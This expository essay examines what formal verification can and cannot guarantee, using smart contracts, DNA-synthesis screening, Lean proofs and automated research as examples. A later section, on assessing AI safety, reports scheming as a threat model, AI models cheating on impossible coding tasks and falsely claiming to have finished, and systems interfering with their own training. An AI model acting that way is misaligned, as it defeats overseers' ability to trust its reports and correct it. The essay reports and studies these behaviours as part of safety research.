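The attacks on The DAO, Euler, Balancer, Mango Markets and Beanstalk cost about $674 million in total. The DAO and Euler account for 38% of that, and in both cases the developers clearly had the missing property in mind. Including Balancer and Beanstalk raises the share to 84%, but this relies on hindsight, because someone would have had to think of the right property beforehand. Preventing the loss at Mango Markets would have required a better model of prices. Five famous cases are not a representative sample, and these percentages probably overstate what verification could do, because thieves take much of their money without exploiting faulty contracts.

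The analysis firm Chainalysis estimated that about $2.2 billion of cryptocurrency was stolen in 2024, and attributed about 44% of this to stolen private keys, the secret codes that authorise payments. A contract accepts the right key from a thief just as it does from the owner, so even perfect verification of every contract would have prevented at most 56% of the losses. The preventable share was probably much lower, because faulty code caused only some of the other losses. For 2025, Chainalysis counted more than $3.4 billion in thefts, including about $1.5 billion from one exchange, Bybit. Attackers had tampered with the display that Bybit's staff saw, so the staff approved what looked like a routine transfer, and the contract carried out the instructions they had actually signed.

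## Screening DNA orders: a disputed case

An order for synthetic DNA is as exact as a payment instruction. The customer sends a string of the letters A, C, G and T, which stand for DNA's four building blocks, and a supplier makes a molecule with that sequence. Some laboratories make their own with a benchtop machine. Researchers use synthetic DNA to develop cancer treatments and vaccines, but *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024) notes that people could also use it to make pathogens. A program can easily test the letters in an order, but whether the molecule would hurt anyone depends on biology. Supporters and critics of formal guarantees have argued about this example in more detail than about any other.

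### Machines that need a proof to run

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro proposed protecting dangerous equipment with "provable contracts", secure hardware that checks whether an action meets a formal specification before the equipment carries it out. They describe a provable contract as a smart contract extended to physical devices such as drones, robots and chemical synthesizers. A DNA machine with this hardware "would not operate without a proof of safety". An AI system could write the proof but not the program that checks it. If someone tampered with the machine, it would erase its cryptographic keys and stop working.

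"A proof of safety" could mean a proof that the molecule is harmless, or only a proof that the order follows the rules. In the paper, Tegmark and Omohundro write that AI systems for biochemical design would produce only designs that were "provably safe for humans", which sounds like the first. But they also list checking a digital signature among the things a provable contract might do, which fits the second.

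Dalrymple and colleagues also make a broad claim and a narrow one. In their worked example, the specification is to reject any sequence that could help produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or other harmful substances, and to accept sequences that are good for human health. The world model describes the relationship between molecular structure and disease, and an AI system verifies that the risk from each sequence stays below a conservative bound. Elsewhere they make the narrow claim, listing synthesizers that provably cannot make "certain pathogens" among the tasks that need no complex specification.

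### Why nobody can compute harm

Andrew Dickson, a critic of these proposals, objects to the broad version. He argues that precisely predicting what a new virus would do to people requires simulating the virus and a whole human body over several years. In 2022 researchers at the University of Illinois simulated a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, which was about the limit at the time. A human body has roughly 36 trillion cells, and a year is about 26,000 times as long as 20 minutes. Simulating a body for a year would therefore take nearly 10¹⁸ times as much computation, even if human cells were as simple as that one.

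The simulation would also need to start from an accurate description of a body. Dickson points out that when scientists at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain, the data filled 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a whole brain would need about 1.4 million petabytes.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing software, makes a similar objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says the proposal would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He argues that biologists don't yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, so nobody could write an accurate world model even with unlimited computing power.

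A supporter of machine-checked proofs also compared the problem with verifying software. Programmers can often prove that a program does what they want, but proving that it will never trigger an unknown fault in another system is much harder, because that requires a description of every system it might interact with. Proving a piece of DNA harmless is like the second task, except that biologists know far less about cells than programmers know about software.

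These objections defeat the broad version for now. The specification depends on the word "harmful", which no program can evaluate, and nobody has a world model that covers everything a sequence might do. The objections don't rule out a narrower guarantee, and two of the proposal's defenders have suggested one.

### First reply: an approved list

Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark had meant for a biosafety board to list the safe sequences and for the machine to make only those. Their original paper was less clear, and it gave critics good reason to think the machine itself would determine which sequences are safe.

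The board would sign each approved sequence with a secret cryptographic key. The machine would hold the matching public key, which can confirm a signature but can't create one. The specification is then a single safety property, that the machine makes a sequence only if the board has signed it. The signature serves as the certificate, and checking it requires no biology.

Engineers would prove that no input can make the machine produce an unsigned sequence. The proof would assume that nobody has stolen the board's key and that the actual machine matches the design. Dickson doubts that a buyer could confirm the second assumption, because it would mean comparing every wire and transistor with the plans. Tegmark and Omohundro list tamper detection among their open problems and say they would like a proof that the device detects every physically possible attack. They also note that vandals could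 easily shut down a device that disables itself when someone interferes with it.

The board would still have to judge whether the approved sequences are harmless, because the proof would not show this. If the board approves a harmful sequence by mistake, the machine will make it. Omohundro compares the board to the committees that already approve risky work in biohazard laboratories. He suggests that the signature could come from a government database of safe sequences or from a committee that oversees new research.

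The main drawback of the list is that it would hinder research on new sequences. There are 4¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of 100 letters, a number with 61 digits, so almost none of them would be on the list. Suppose a laboratory has approval for a sequence of 1,000 letters and wants to test the effect of changing one letter. Each letter has three alternatives, which makes 3,000 new sequences. Changing two letters at once gives about 4.5 million. The board could hardly review them one by one. It could approve all small changes to an approved sequence, but then it would again need biological grounds for believing that none of those changes is dangerous.

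An approved list would therefore suit a hospital that orders the same diagnostic material every month much better than a laboratory that designs new proteins.

### Second reply: can it enter a human cell?

Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the paper with Dalrymple, defends a more ambitious guarantee. She agrees that nobody can predict exactly how ill a virus would make a particular person. But a virus has to get into human cells to infect anyone, and she argues that we could check for this without simulating the whole body. We would pair every protein the virus codes for with every protein on the surface of human cells, and calculate whether any pair would let the virus in. Each calculation would cover only a tiny patch of cell membrane.

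This would be a sound over-approximation, like the upper temperature limit in the chilled-food van. It would treat every virus able to enter human cells as dangerous, without predicting what any of them would do.

However, the limit for the van rests on well-understood physics, and the protein calculations would have to be almost as dependable. Suppose a virus has 10 proteins and human cells have 5,000 relevant surface proteins, which makes 50,000 pairs. Even if the chance of wrongly clearing each pair is at most one in a million, the chance of at least one mistake could be as high as 5%.

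The proof would also assume that the list of human proteins is complete, including variants that only some people have, and that the virus won't later mutate and become able to enter cells. Even then, it would cover only infection. Dalrymple and colleagues also include toxic substances in their specification, and these can harm people without infecting them.

Ammann accepts that the test would also block useful products, because some gene therapies work by entering human cells and many drugs bind to proteins on the cell surface. To reduce this loss, she suggests building a library of antibodies that neutralize the flagged proteins. The machine would then refuse only sequences for which nobody could find an antibody. Hospitals would need to be able to make the antibodies quickly, and a monitoring system would look for the flagged sequences in the environment. She says this is beyond current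 capabilities.

Adding the library would change the guarantee from a claim that the product can't enter human cells to a claim that, if it does infect people, someone will notice in time and enough hospitals will have the right antibody. The second claim depends on budgets and supply chains as well as biology.

Who makes the decisions is less obvious under this scheme than under Omohundro's, because the decisions are hidden in the settings. Somebody has to choose how strongly two proteins must bind before the test flags them. A low threshold blocks more medicines, and a high one risks missing a dangerous virus. A biosafety board might end up making that choice too.

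### What suppliers check in 2026

Real screening is less ambitious than either proposal. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes the usual process from a supplier's point of view. The company compares the order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If something matches, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

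The first step can be formally specified. The rule "flag any order that closely matches a listed hazard" becomes exact once someone supplies the list and defines a close match. But the rule measures resemblance rather than danger, so it may flag a harmless gene that a pathogen also has, and it might miss a dangerous new design that resembles nothing on the list.

Regulators have tried to close this specification gap. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, reported that from 13 October a US standard would require suppliers to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, whether or not they resemble a listed hazard. This is closer to what people want from screening, but it again requires suppliers to determine whether a sequence is dangerous, which Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds say nobody can compute. As of 2 October, the guidance on how to apply the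 standard had still not appeared.

The second step depends on human judgement, since no program can tell whether a customer's explanation is honest. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes an automated system that handles part of this step with digital permits. Authorized laboratories can show a permit to obtain hazardous DNA. The system doesn't need to assess their motives because whoever issued the permit has already done so, much as Omohundro's board would judge a sequence before signing it.

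The same system is designed to keep both the customer's order and the definition of a hazard secret. Dalrymple and colleagues favor formal specifications partly because outsiders can inspect and challenge them. But a public list of dangerous sequences could be dangerous, so in this field only a few people can check whether the specification is good.

### Who has to screen

Until recently, screening in the United States was mostly voluntary. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, follow a common procedure, and by a 2024 estimate they accounted for about 80% of the world's DNA synthesis. Gammack calls this "largely an honor system", because a company that skips the checks can take orders away from companies that do them. He works for a supplier that already screens, so stricter rules would also help his company against cheaper rivals.

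On 5 November 2026, the US government issued a national policy on screening. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a summary of a report in *Science*, researchers with federal funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from approved suppliers, which must verify their customers and screen their orders. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has to do much of the work. The bioengineer Drew Endy welcomed the policy but said it was uncertain whether NIST would get the money.

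The policy doesn't cover research without federal funding, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls on Congress to close that gap. A Senate bill introduced in January would close it by having the Secretary of Commerce require suppliers to screen both orders and customers, as Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* explains. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules could also spread abroad, because foreign suppliers will want to keep selling to American customers.

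Supporters of screening measure its success with tests. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026) lists the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. They include having 90% of suppliers correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic trials and keeping DNA cheap and easy for legitimate customers to get. A good result in such trials would be valuable, but it would cover only the orders tested.

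### Replacing the question

Let H be the set of all sequences that could harm people. Nobody can write a program that decides whether a sequence is in H, so each workable scheme uses a different set that a program can handle:

- A machine that provably can't make certain pathogens uses a list of forbidden sequences. It protects people only from hazards that someone has already listed, but it hardly interferes with other research.
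- Omohundro's machine uses a list of approved sequences. If the board has kept everything in H off the list, the machine is safe even against hazards that nobody has discovered, but researchers have to wait for approval of anything new.
- Ammann's test, if biologists can make it work, would assess new sequences without a board having to review each one, but it would block some medicines and miss harms other than infection.

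In each case engineers could prove that the machine respects the set, but people still have to judge how well the set matches H. Replacing H with the set is worthwhile when they can accept what the set leaves out. A forbidden list is a reasonable minimum for every machine, since few customers have a legitimate need for the listed sequences and those who do could apply for a permit. An approved list makes sense where most orders are routine, or where a single mistake would be serious enough to justify delaying research.

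## Which parts of scientific research can be checked formally

Nobody can prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, because too much of the argument depends on unknown biology. But most scientific studies include some steps that a program can check. Suppose a team of chemists wants to know whether a charcoal filter removes cooking smells. Their study has five parts:

- a derivation of an equation for how much gas the charcoal can hold
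- measurements, taken with a gas sensor and by asking 20 volunteers to rate the smell from 1 to 5
- code that turns the raw data into results
- statistics that summarise the results in the published paper
- an interpretation, such as "the filter works in ordinary kitchens"

A program can check nearly all of the derivation, some of the code and statistics, and very little of the measurements and interpretation.

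### How Lean accepts a proof

Derivations are the easiest part of research to check, and pure mathematics consists mostly of derivations. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs. A user might state that the sum of two even numbers is even. The user could prove this by writing the numbers as 2m and 2n and showing that their sum is 2(m + n). Lean breaks the proof into tiny steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each step against the rules of logic. The statement is the formal specification, the proof is the certificate and the kernel is the checker. There is no model gap because the statement is only about numbers.

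Users can leave gaps in a proof with the keyword "sorry", which makes Lean accept a step without proof. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, by noze, points out that Lean then also accepts everything built on that step. A program can easily find these gaps, though.

Until recently, writing a proof in Lean took experts so long that few bothered. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, this changed in the summer of 2026. In September, a group of Anthropic's AI agents formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and by November they could do it in 30 hours. A start-up called Axiom Math then formalized the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof spans tens of thousands of pages. The company reported finding 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable.

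On 20 November, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics, which he had found with the company's AI system Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* explains that the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, with no ordinary paper. The next day, two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof, so mathematicians knew that the hypothesis was true before they had worked out why. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations used several independent checkers, including two that have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof.

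### Someone still has to read the statement

Lean checks a proof of the statement in the file, which may not be the statement in the title. The twin prime conjecture, for example, says that there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is also prime. Here are two attempts to write it exactly:

1. For every number n, there is a prime p such that p is greater than n and p + 2 is prime.
2. For every number n, there is a prime p such that, if p is greater than n, then p + 2 is prime.

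The first statement is the conjecture. The second is trivial, because 5 is prime and so p = 3 works for every n. Lean would accept a very short proof of the second without an error message, and only a reader would notice the specification gap between it and the conjecture.

The reader also has to know the definitions. In Lean's library, dividing by zero gives zero, and subtracting 3 from 2 gives zero if both are natural numbers. These conventions are convenient for programmers but can change the meaning of an ordinary-looking statement.

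A correct Lean proof of a paper's theorem doesn't show that the paper's own argument is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a faulty proof that factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the expression equals 1. The correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked the chatbot to write the faulty proof in Lean, it returned a correct proof instead, which Lean accepted.

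Something similar happened with OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which the company published in September 2026 as a paper and a Lean proof. Bastounis and colleagues found that one estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean version requires five and is therefore weaker. Elsewhere, the paper and the Lean proof use different arguments for different bounds. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The theorem probably holds, but someone who uses an intermediate result from the paper can't rely on the Lean proof to support it.

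Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than predicting whether any given program will ever stop, a problem no program can solve. But that result covers all possible texts, so it doesn't prevent people or AI systems from comparing one paper with one Lean file. *Unit* (2026), which describes a proof checker, recommends making the comparison easier by giving each lemma in the text its own counterpart in the formal proof.

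### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, grouped into 372 results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, said the company was sharing Lean versions of "many of the proofs". Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the share of results with Lean versions at 42% (about 156 of 372), while Quanta Magazine says about a third.

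A day later, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. One had a sign error that invalidated its main argument, and the other two relied on it. The company also revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). A sign error is the sort of mistake that a proof checker catches.

Outsiders have confirmed little of this work. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, one of which had a Lean proof. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expected some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre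 errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he was mainly worried about the results without a Lean proof.

The best-known manuscript is about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the primes are spaced. The Riemann Hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. The manuscript's weaker claim is that none has a real part above 7/8. The manuscript is 199 pages long, but Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement takes nine lines and uses the standard library's definition of the zeta function. Checking those lines and the definition is much less work than refereeing the whole manuscript. Alpöge's proof of the full hypothesis has since confirmed the weaker claim by another route, though that doesn't show that every argument in the manuscript is sound.

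Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new. In August, OpenAI published ten results with Lean proofs, and experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used earlier ideas without properly citing them.

### Derivations in chemistry and physics

The chemists' equation for the charcoal filter comes from a theory by Irving Langmuir. It treats the charcoal's surface as a set of sites, each of which can hold one gas molecule. Let θ be the fraction of sites that are occupied and P the pressure of the gas. Molecules land on empty sites at a rate aP(1 − θ) and leave occupied sites at a rate dθ, where a and d are constants. When the two rates balance,

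aP(1 − θ) = dθ

Solving for θ and writing K for a/d gives

θ = KP / (1 + KP)

If KP = 1, half the sites are occupied. Textbooks seldom mention that this derivation requires d to be nonzero, so that molecules sometimes leave. If d were zero, the charcoal would eventually fill up. But Lean defines a/0 as 0, so K would be 0 and the formula would give an empty surface. The statement is therefore false without the condition d ≠ 0, and Lean accepts a proof only once the user adds it.

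Bobbin, Sharlin and colleagues (2024), in *Formalizing Chemical Physics Using the Lean Theorem Prover*, formalized this theory and an extension called BET, in which molecules can pile up in layers. They report that Lean required mathematical conditions that the original papers hadn't stated. The BET derivation, for example, uses the infinite sum 1 + x + x² + … = 1/(1 − x), which holds only if x is between −1 and 1. At x = 2, the formula gives −1, though every term in the sum is positive.

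These omissions were harmless, since chemists would not use the equations where they make no sense. A case from particle physics was more serious. *Formalizing the Stability of the Two Higgs Doublet Model Potential into Lean* (Tooby-Smith, 2026) describes an attempt to formalize a widely cited 2006 paper about when this model has a stable lowest energy. The attempt revealed an error that invalidated the 2006 paper's main theorem.

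Lean can't check whether the chemists' charcoal behaves as Langmuir assumed. The derivation requires that all sites are identical and that adsorbed molecules don't interact, but real charcoal is irregular. In Lean these requirements are premises, and the theorem establishes only what follows from them. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result has the same limitation. It shows that solutions to the equations can break down, but the equations treat a fluid as continuous, whereas water consists of molecules. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that water in a pipe will ever reach infinite speed.

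### Averages that cannot occur

Suppose the paper on the filter reports that the 20 volunteers gave the smell an average rating of 3.48. Each rating is a whole number, so the total must also be a whole number, but 20 × 3.48 = 69.6. A total of 69 would give an average of 3.45, and a total of 70 would give 3.50. The paper must therefore contain a mistake, and anyone can prove this without seeing the data.

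The GRIM test, which Brown and Heathers (2017) introduced in *The GRIM Test*, checks whether a reported average is mathematically possible. Of the 260 psychology papers they examined, they could test 71. About half of those had at least one impossible average, and more than a fifth had several. Brown and Heathers obtained the data for nine papers, and all nine contained at least one error.

The test doesn't identify the mistake. The volunteers' average may be a misprint, or there may have been 21 volunteers, since 21 ratings adding up to 73 do average 3.48. The test also works only for small samples. With 20 ratings, a random number with two decimal places would fail the test 80% of the time, but with 100 ratings every such number is a possible average.

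Another program, statcheck, recalculates p-values from the test results reported alongside them. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect, and researchers conventionally call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Suppose a paper compares two groups of 15 people and reports "t(28) = 1.90, p = 0.04". The correct p-value for that t is about 0.07, so the result isn't significant. For *The Prevalence of Statistical Reporting Errors in Psychology* (2016), Nuijten and colleagues ran statcheck on more than 250,000 p-values from eight journals. Half of the papers had at least one p-value that didn't match its test, and one in eight had a mismatch that might have changed the conclusion. Some of these mismatches may be false alarms, because researchers sometimes adjust p-values deliberately when they run many tests.

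Both programs only find contradictions. A researcher who invented 20 ratings and averaged them correctly would pass.

### Rerunning the code

Other scientists can download the chemists' data and code and rerun the analysis. If they get the same numbers, the analysis is reproducible. This rules out copying errors and some kinds of fraud, but not mistakes in the code, which recur on every run. Suppose the sensor records a zero whenever it loses its signal, and one kitchen's readings are 40, 42, 38 and 0. The code will report an average of 30 every time, although the three real readings average 40. The filter therefore appears to have removed a quarter of the smell.

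A formal specification could prevent this, for example by requiring the average to leave out readings taken without a signal. But someone has to think of that requirement, and some choices have no single right answer. In 2010, the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that the economies of countries with very high public debt had shrunk by 0.1% a year on average. Herndon, Ash and Pollin obtained the original spreadsheet, found that a formula had left out five countries, and calculated growth of 2.2% (*Does High Public Debt Consistently Stifle Economic Growth?*, 2013). Most of the difference came from choices about which years to include and how to weight the countries. In the original calculation, one bad year in New Zealand counted as much as 19 years in Britain. A checker could have caught the missing countries if the specification required all of them, but economists would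 still have had to decide on the weights.

### From a reading to a quantity

The chemists' gas sensor measures electrical resistance, not smell. The resistance changes when certain vapours reach the sensor, and a formula converts it into a concentration. Lean can confirm that the conversion's arithmetic is correct. But steam may also change the resistance, so the sensor might register steam from boiling pasta as a smell.

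The chemists can calibrate the sensor with a bottle of gas of known concentration, but someone had to measure that concentration with another instrument, which also needed calibration. Each calibration relies on a claim about a physical object, and a proof can only take such claims as premises. The chemists could assume a limit on the sensor's error, as with the train's sensor, but that limit would come from past tests, which may not have included pasta.

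In 2011, physicists in Italy reported that neutrinos from CERN, about 730 km away, were arriving some 60 billionths of a second sooner than light would have. The statistics were strong, but the team later found that a loose fibre-optic cable had delayed a timing signal. No proof about the equations could have revealed this fault, because the equations didn't describe the cable.

The volunteers' ratings are even harder to connect to what they are meant to measure, because a rating of 4 may mean different things to different people and there is no reference standard for unpleasantness.

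### Consistency as a target

The physicists looked for a fault because their result contradicted the theory of relativity. This suggests a more modest goal for formal methods in science, which is to check models for consistency instead of correctness. A program can look for contradictions within a model, between two models, or between a model and the data.

Contradictions within a model matter because any statement can be proved from them. If a model's premises are that charcoal has 100 sites, of which 80 are occupied and 30 are empty, Lean will accept a proof from them that the filter can hold a million tonnes of gas. One set of values that satisfies every premise is enough to show that a model has no contradictions. The values a = d = P = 1 and θ = 1/2 satisfy Langmuir's equation, since both rates are then 1/2.

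ARIA has plans for the other two kinds of check. It wants software that lets many people and AI agents work on the same model and shows them which constraint they have violated when their changes clash. It also wants monitors that compare new observations with the model while a system is running. It describes this monitoring as an extra layer of defence, so checking consistency would supplement its proofs.

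Consistency is easier to check than correctness, but it supports much weaker conclusions. A contradiction shows that there is a fault in the theory, the instrument or the code, but not which one. Agreement shows even less, because rival models can fit the same data. For example, if a smell fades during a test of charcoal, the charcoal may have absorbed it, or the volunteers may have opened their windows. A model vague enough to allow almost any result is also consistent with almost any data. A gatekeeper needs a model that includes everything that can happen, and agreement with past observations doesn't establish that a model does.

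### Reproducible work that experts rejected

The last part of the study, its interpretation, is the hardest to check. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents carry out a whole project once given a research question. The questions came from two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and one about detecting when new data differ from what a model is used to. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model usage, plus computing time for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as if for a leading conference.

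The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. They also supplied code to reproduce every result, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The main problem was judgement. In the second project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none of them helped, and concluded that no such signal would. One author called this "a huge leap". The conclusion doesn't follow logically, but neither does any generalization from experiments, and there is no rule for how many failed attempts are enough. The agent's own AI reviewer raised the same objection. The agents mostly responded to such criticism by adding caveats instead of running better experiments, and both finished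 with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Two projects are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approach. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways on one of the questions, but newer models may do better. Experts still have to judge the quality of research, whether people or AI systems do it, and they often disagree. In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second run of the process.

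## Choosing research directions and judging whether an AI system is safe

The experts who rejected the two AI-written papers could read the finished work, but a research group choosing its next project has no results to evaluate yet. A company deciding whether to release an AI system similarly has to judge how the system will behave in situations that haven't arisen.

### Choosing what to study

A funder can write down some conditions for a research programme, such as a budget and a rule that no two projects rely on the same dataset. But the main aim is to pick the projects that will turn out to matter, and no program can compute which ones will.

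The luminiferous aether shows why. If light travelled through an aether, the Earth's motion should make light take slightly longer to travel the same distance in some directions than in others. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to measure this difference. The Earth moves at about a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, and the effect depends on the square of that ratio, so they had to detect a difference of about one part in 100 million. Their instrument was sensitive enough, but the difference they saw was far smaller than the theory predicted.

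Michelson wanted to measure the Earth's speed through the aether, and by that criterion the experiment failed. It is famous today because it provided evidence against the aether. According to Bowkis and colleagues, physicists gave up the idea only after this experiment and Einstein's special theory of relativity, which appeared 18 years later. A specification written in 1887 would have used the concepts of the time, including the aether, which the experiment helped to discredit.

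The value of a project also depends on what other people find. Resolution, a nonprofit founded in 2026, works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. One method it studies is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge an answer. Theorists might prove that the best strategies in a debate are safe, but Resolution points out that the method would be useless if practical training never reached those strategies. The proof's value therefore depends on research about training.

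Experts disagree about research directions too. Resolution's founders think that safety research at AI companies has settled on too few approaches, most of them purely experimental. They hope to raise at least $100 million for their alternative, so they aren't neutral. They also say that people learn through long experience and mentoring which theorems to prove and which experiments to run, and that AI systems can't yet judge this as well as the best researchers.

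### What a safety assessment has to show

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute examine a plan to hand more and more alignment research to AI agents. Each generation of agents would help assess whether the next, more capable generation was safe. If it was, people would release it and use it to assess the one after. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this plan could end in disaster even if the agents don't sabotage the work.

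They call the product of all this research an overall safety assessment. It estimates the probability that the next system is not scheming, or covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. To justify a release, the assessment must show a low risk and be calibrated, so that about 2% of the systems given a 2% risk turn out to be scheming. Weather forecasters can test their calibration on thousands of days, but an AI developer has only a few generations of systems to go on, and a single mistake could be catastrophic.

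Nobody can safely test an advanced system by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so researchers use proxies such as honesty tests, signals from inside the model, and experiments on weaker models deliberately trained to misbehave. Someone then has to judge how much the results reveal about the real system, a fuzzy task on which human judgement may be systematically wrong.

Human researchers make such misjudgements too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect those of AI agents to be harder to spot. Training agents on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as revealing to a model that it is being tested by naming a file "scheming_test.py". As early signs of trouble, the paper cites developers' own tests on coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of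 its attempts at impossible tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors are fairly easy to catch, so their claim about subtler ones is a prediction.

### Tests that fail together

People can combine correct pieces of evidence wrongly. Suppose two tests each miss a hidden fault 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both miss it 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. If they always miss the same faults, both miss it 10% of the time. A developer who assumes independence in the second case underestimates the chance that both tests miss a fault by a factor of ten, even though the 10% figure for each test is correct.

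More tests may not help if they all depend on the same assumption. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a system isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. Suppose there is a 4% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case every test misses the fault. If the theory is right, each test independently misses it 6.25% of the time. Each test's overall miss rate is then 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.0625 = 10%, as before. Two such tests both miss the fault 4.4% of the time, and all ten miss it 4.0% of the time. Treating the ten as independent would give a figure of one in ten billion.

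Checking the tests in pairs can fail to reveal that their misses are related. Suppose three tests each miss half of all faults. The first two are independent, and the third misses a fault exactly when the first two both catch it or both miss it. Any two of the tests then both miss a quarter of faults, just as independent tests would. But all three together also miss a quarter, whereas three independent tests would all miss only an eighth.

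Errors can be shared because the agents have the same weights and training data, the reviewers have the same biases, or the studies use the same methods. The pattern of shared errors can also change suddenly. If a new system learns to interfere with its own training, all the studies that assumed it couldn't will fail at once. A developer could simplify the calculation by relying on a few key papers, but a person or an agent would have to choose them.

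Researchers could measure how often tests fail together by running them on systems with known faults. But people would have introduced most of those faults on purpose, and researchers would still have to judge whether natural faults behave the same way.

### Outcomes that are too dangerous to observe

Physicists could correct their mistake about the aether because measuring light is safe. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* describes a trade-off between safe feedback and direct feedback. For example, testing a drug in a petri dish is safe but may reveal little about its effects on patients, while giving it to a patient is far more informative but could kill them.

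Some tasks can be tested in stages. Developers who want an AI system to make money can let it trade with pretend money, then with real money, and eventually let it run a company. The risk rises gradually, and even an irresponsible developer could learn from several failures. Similarly, it is hard to tell in advance whether an idea for making AI more capable is good, but a good one eventually raises benchmark scores. But the direct test of whether a superintelligent system is aligned is to deploy it, and people might not get a second attempt if the system failed.

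The note acknowledges that this asymmetry depends on how AI develops. If capabilities grow in small steps and lessons from today's systems carry over to later ones, each generation provides fairly safe evidence about the next. But if they jump sharply, the most important evidence may arrive too late.

### Automated researchers with a score to improve

Alignment research also includes problems that people already know how to measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten of these, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and inventing facts. For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing ways to train a small model and testing them. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one processor.

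Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. The score for a benchmark was the fraction of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

If a model's score improves from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, it has closed half the gap to a perfect score of 1. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions across benchmarks, which is zero if the score on any benchmark fails to improve. A separate check rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

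Anthropic reports that the best methods in its experiments closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For each of the ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

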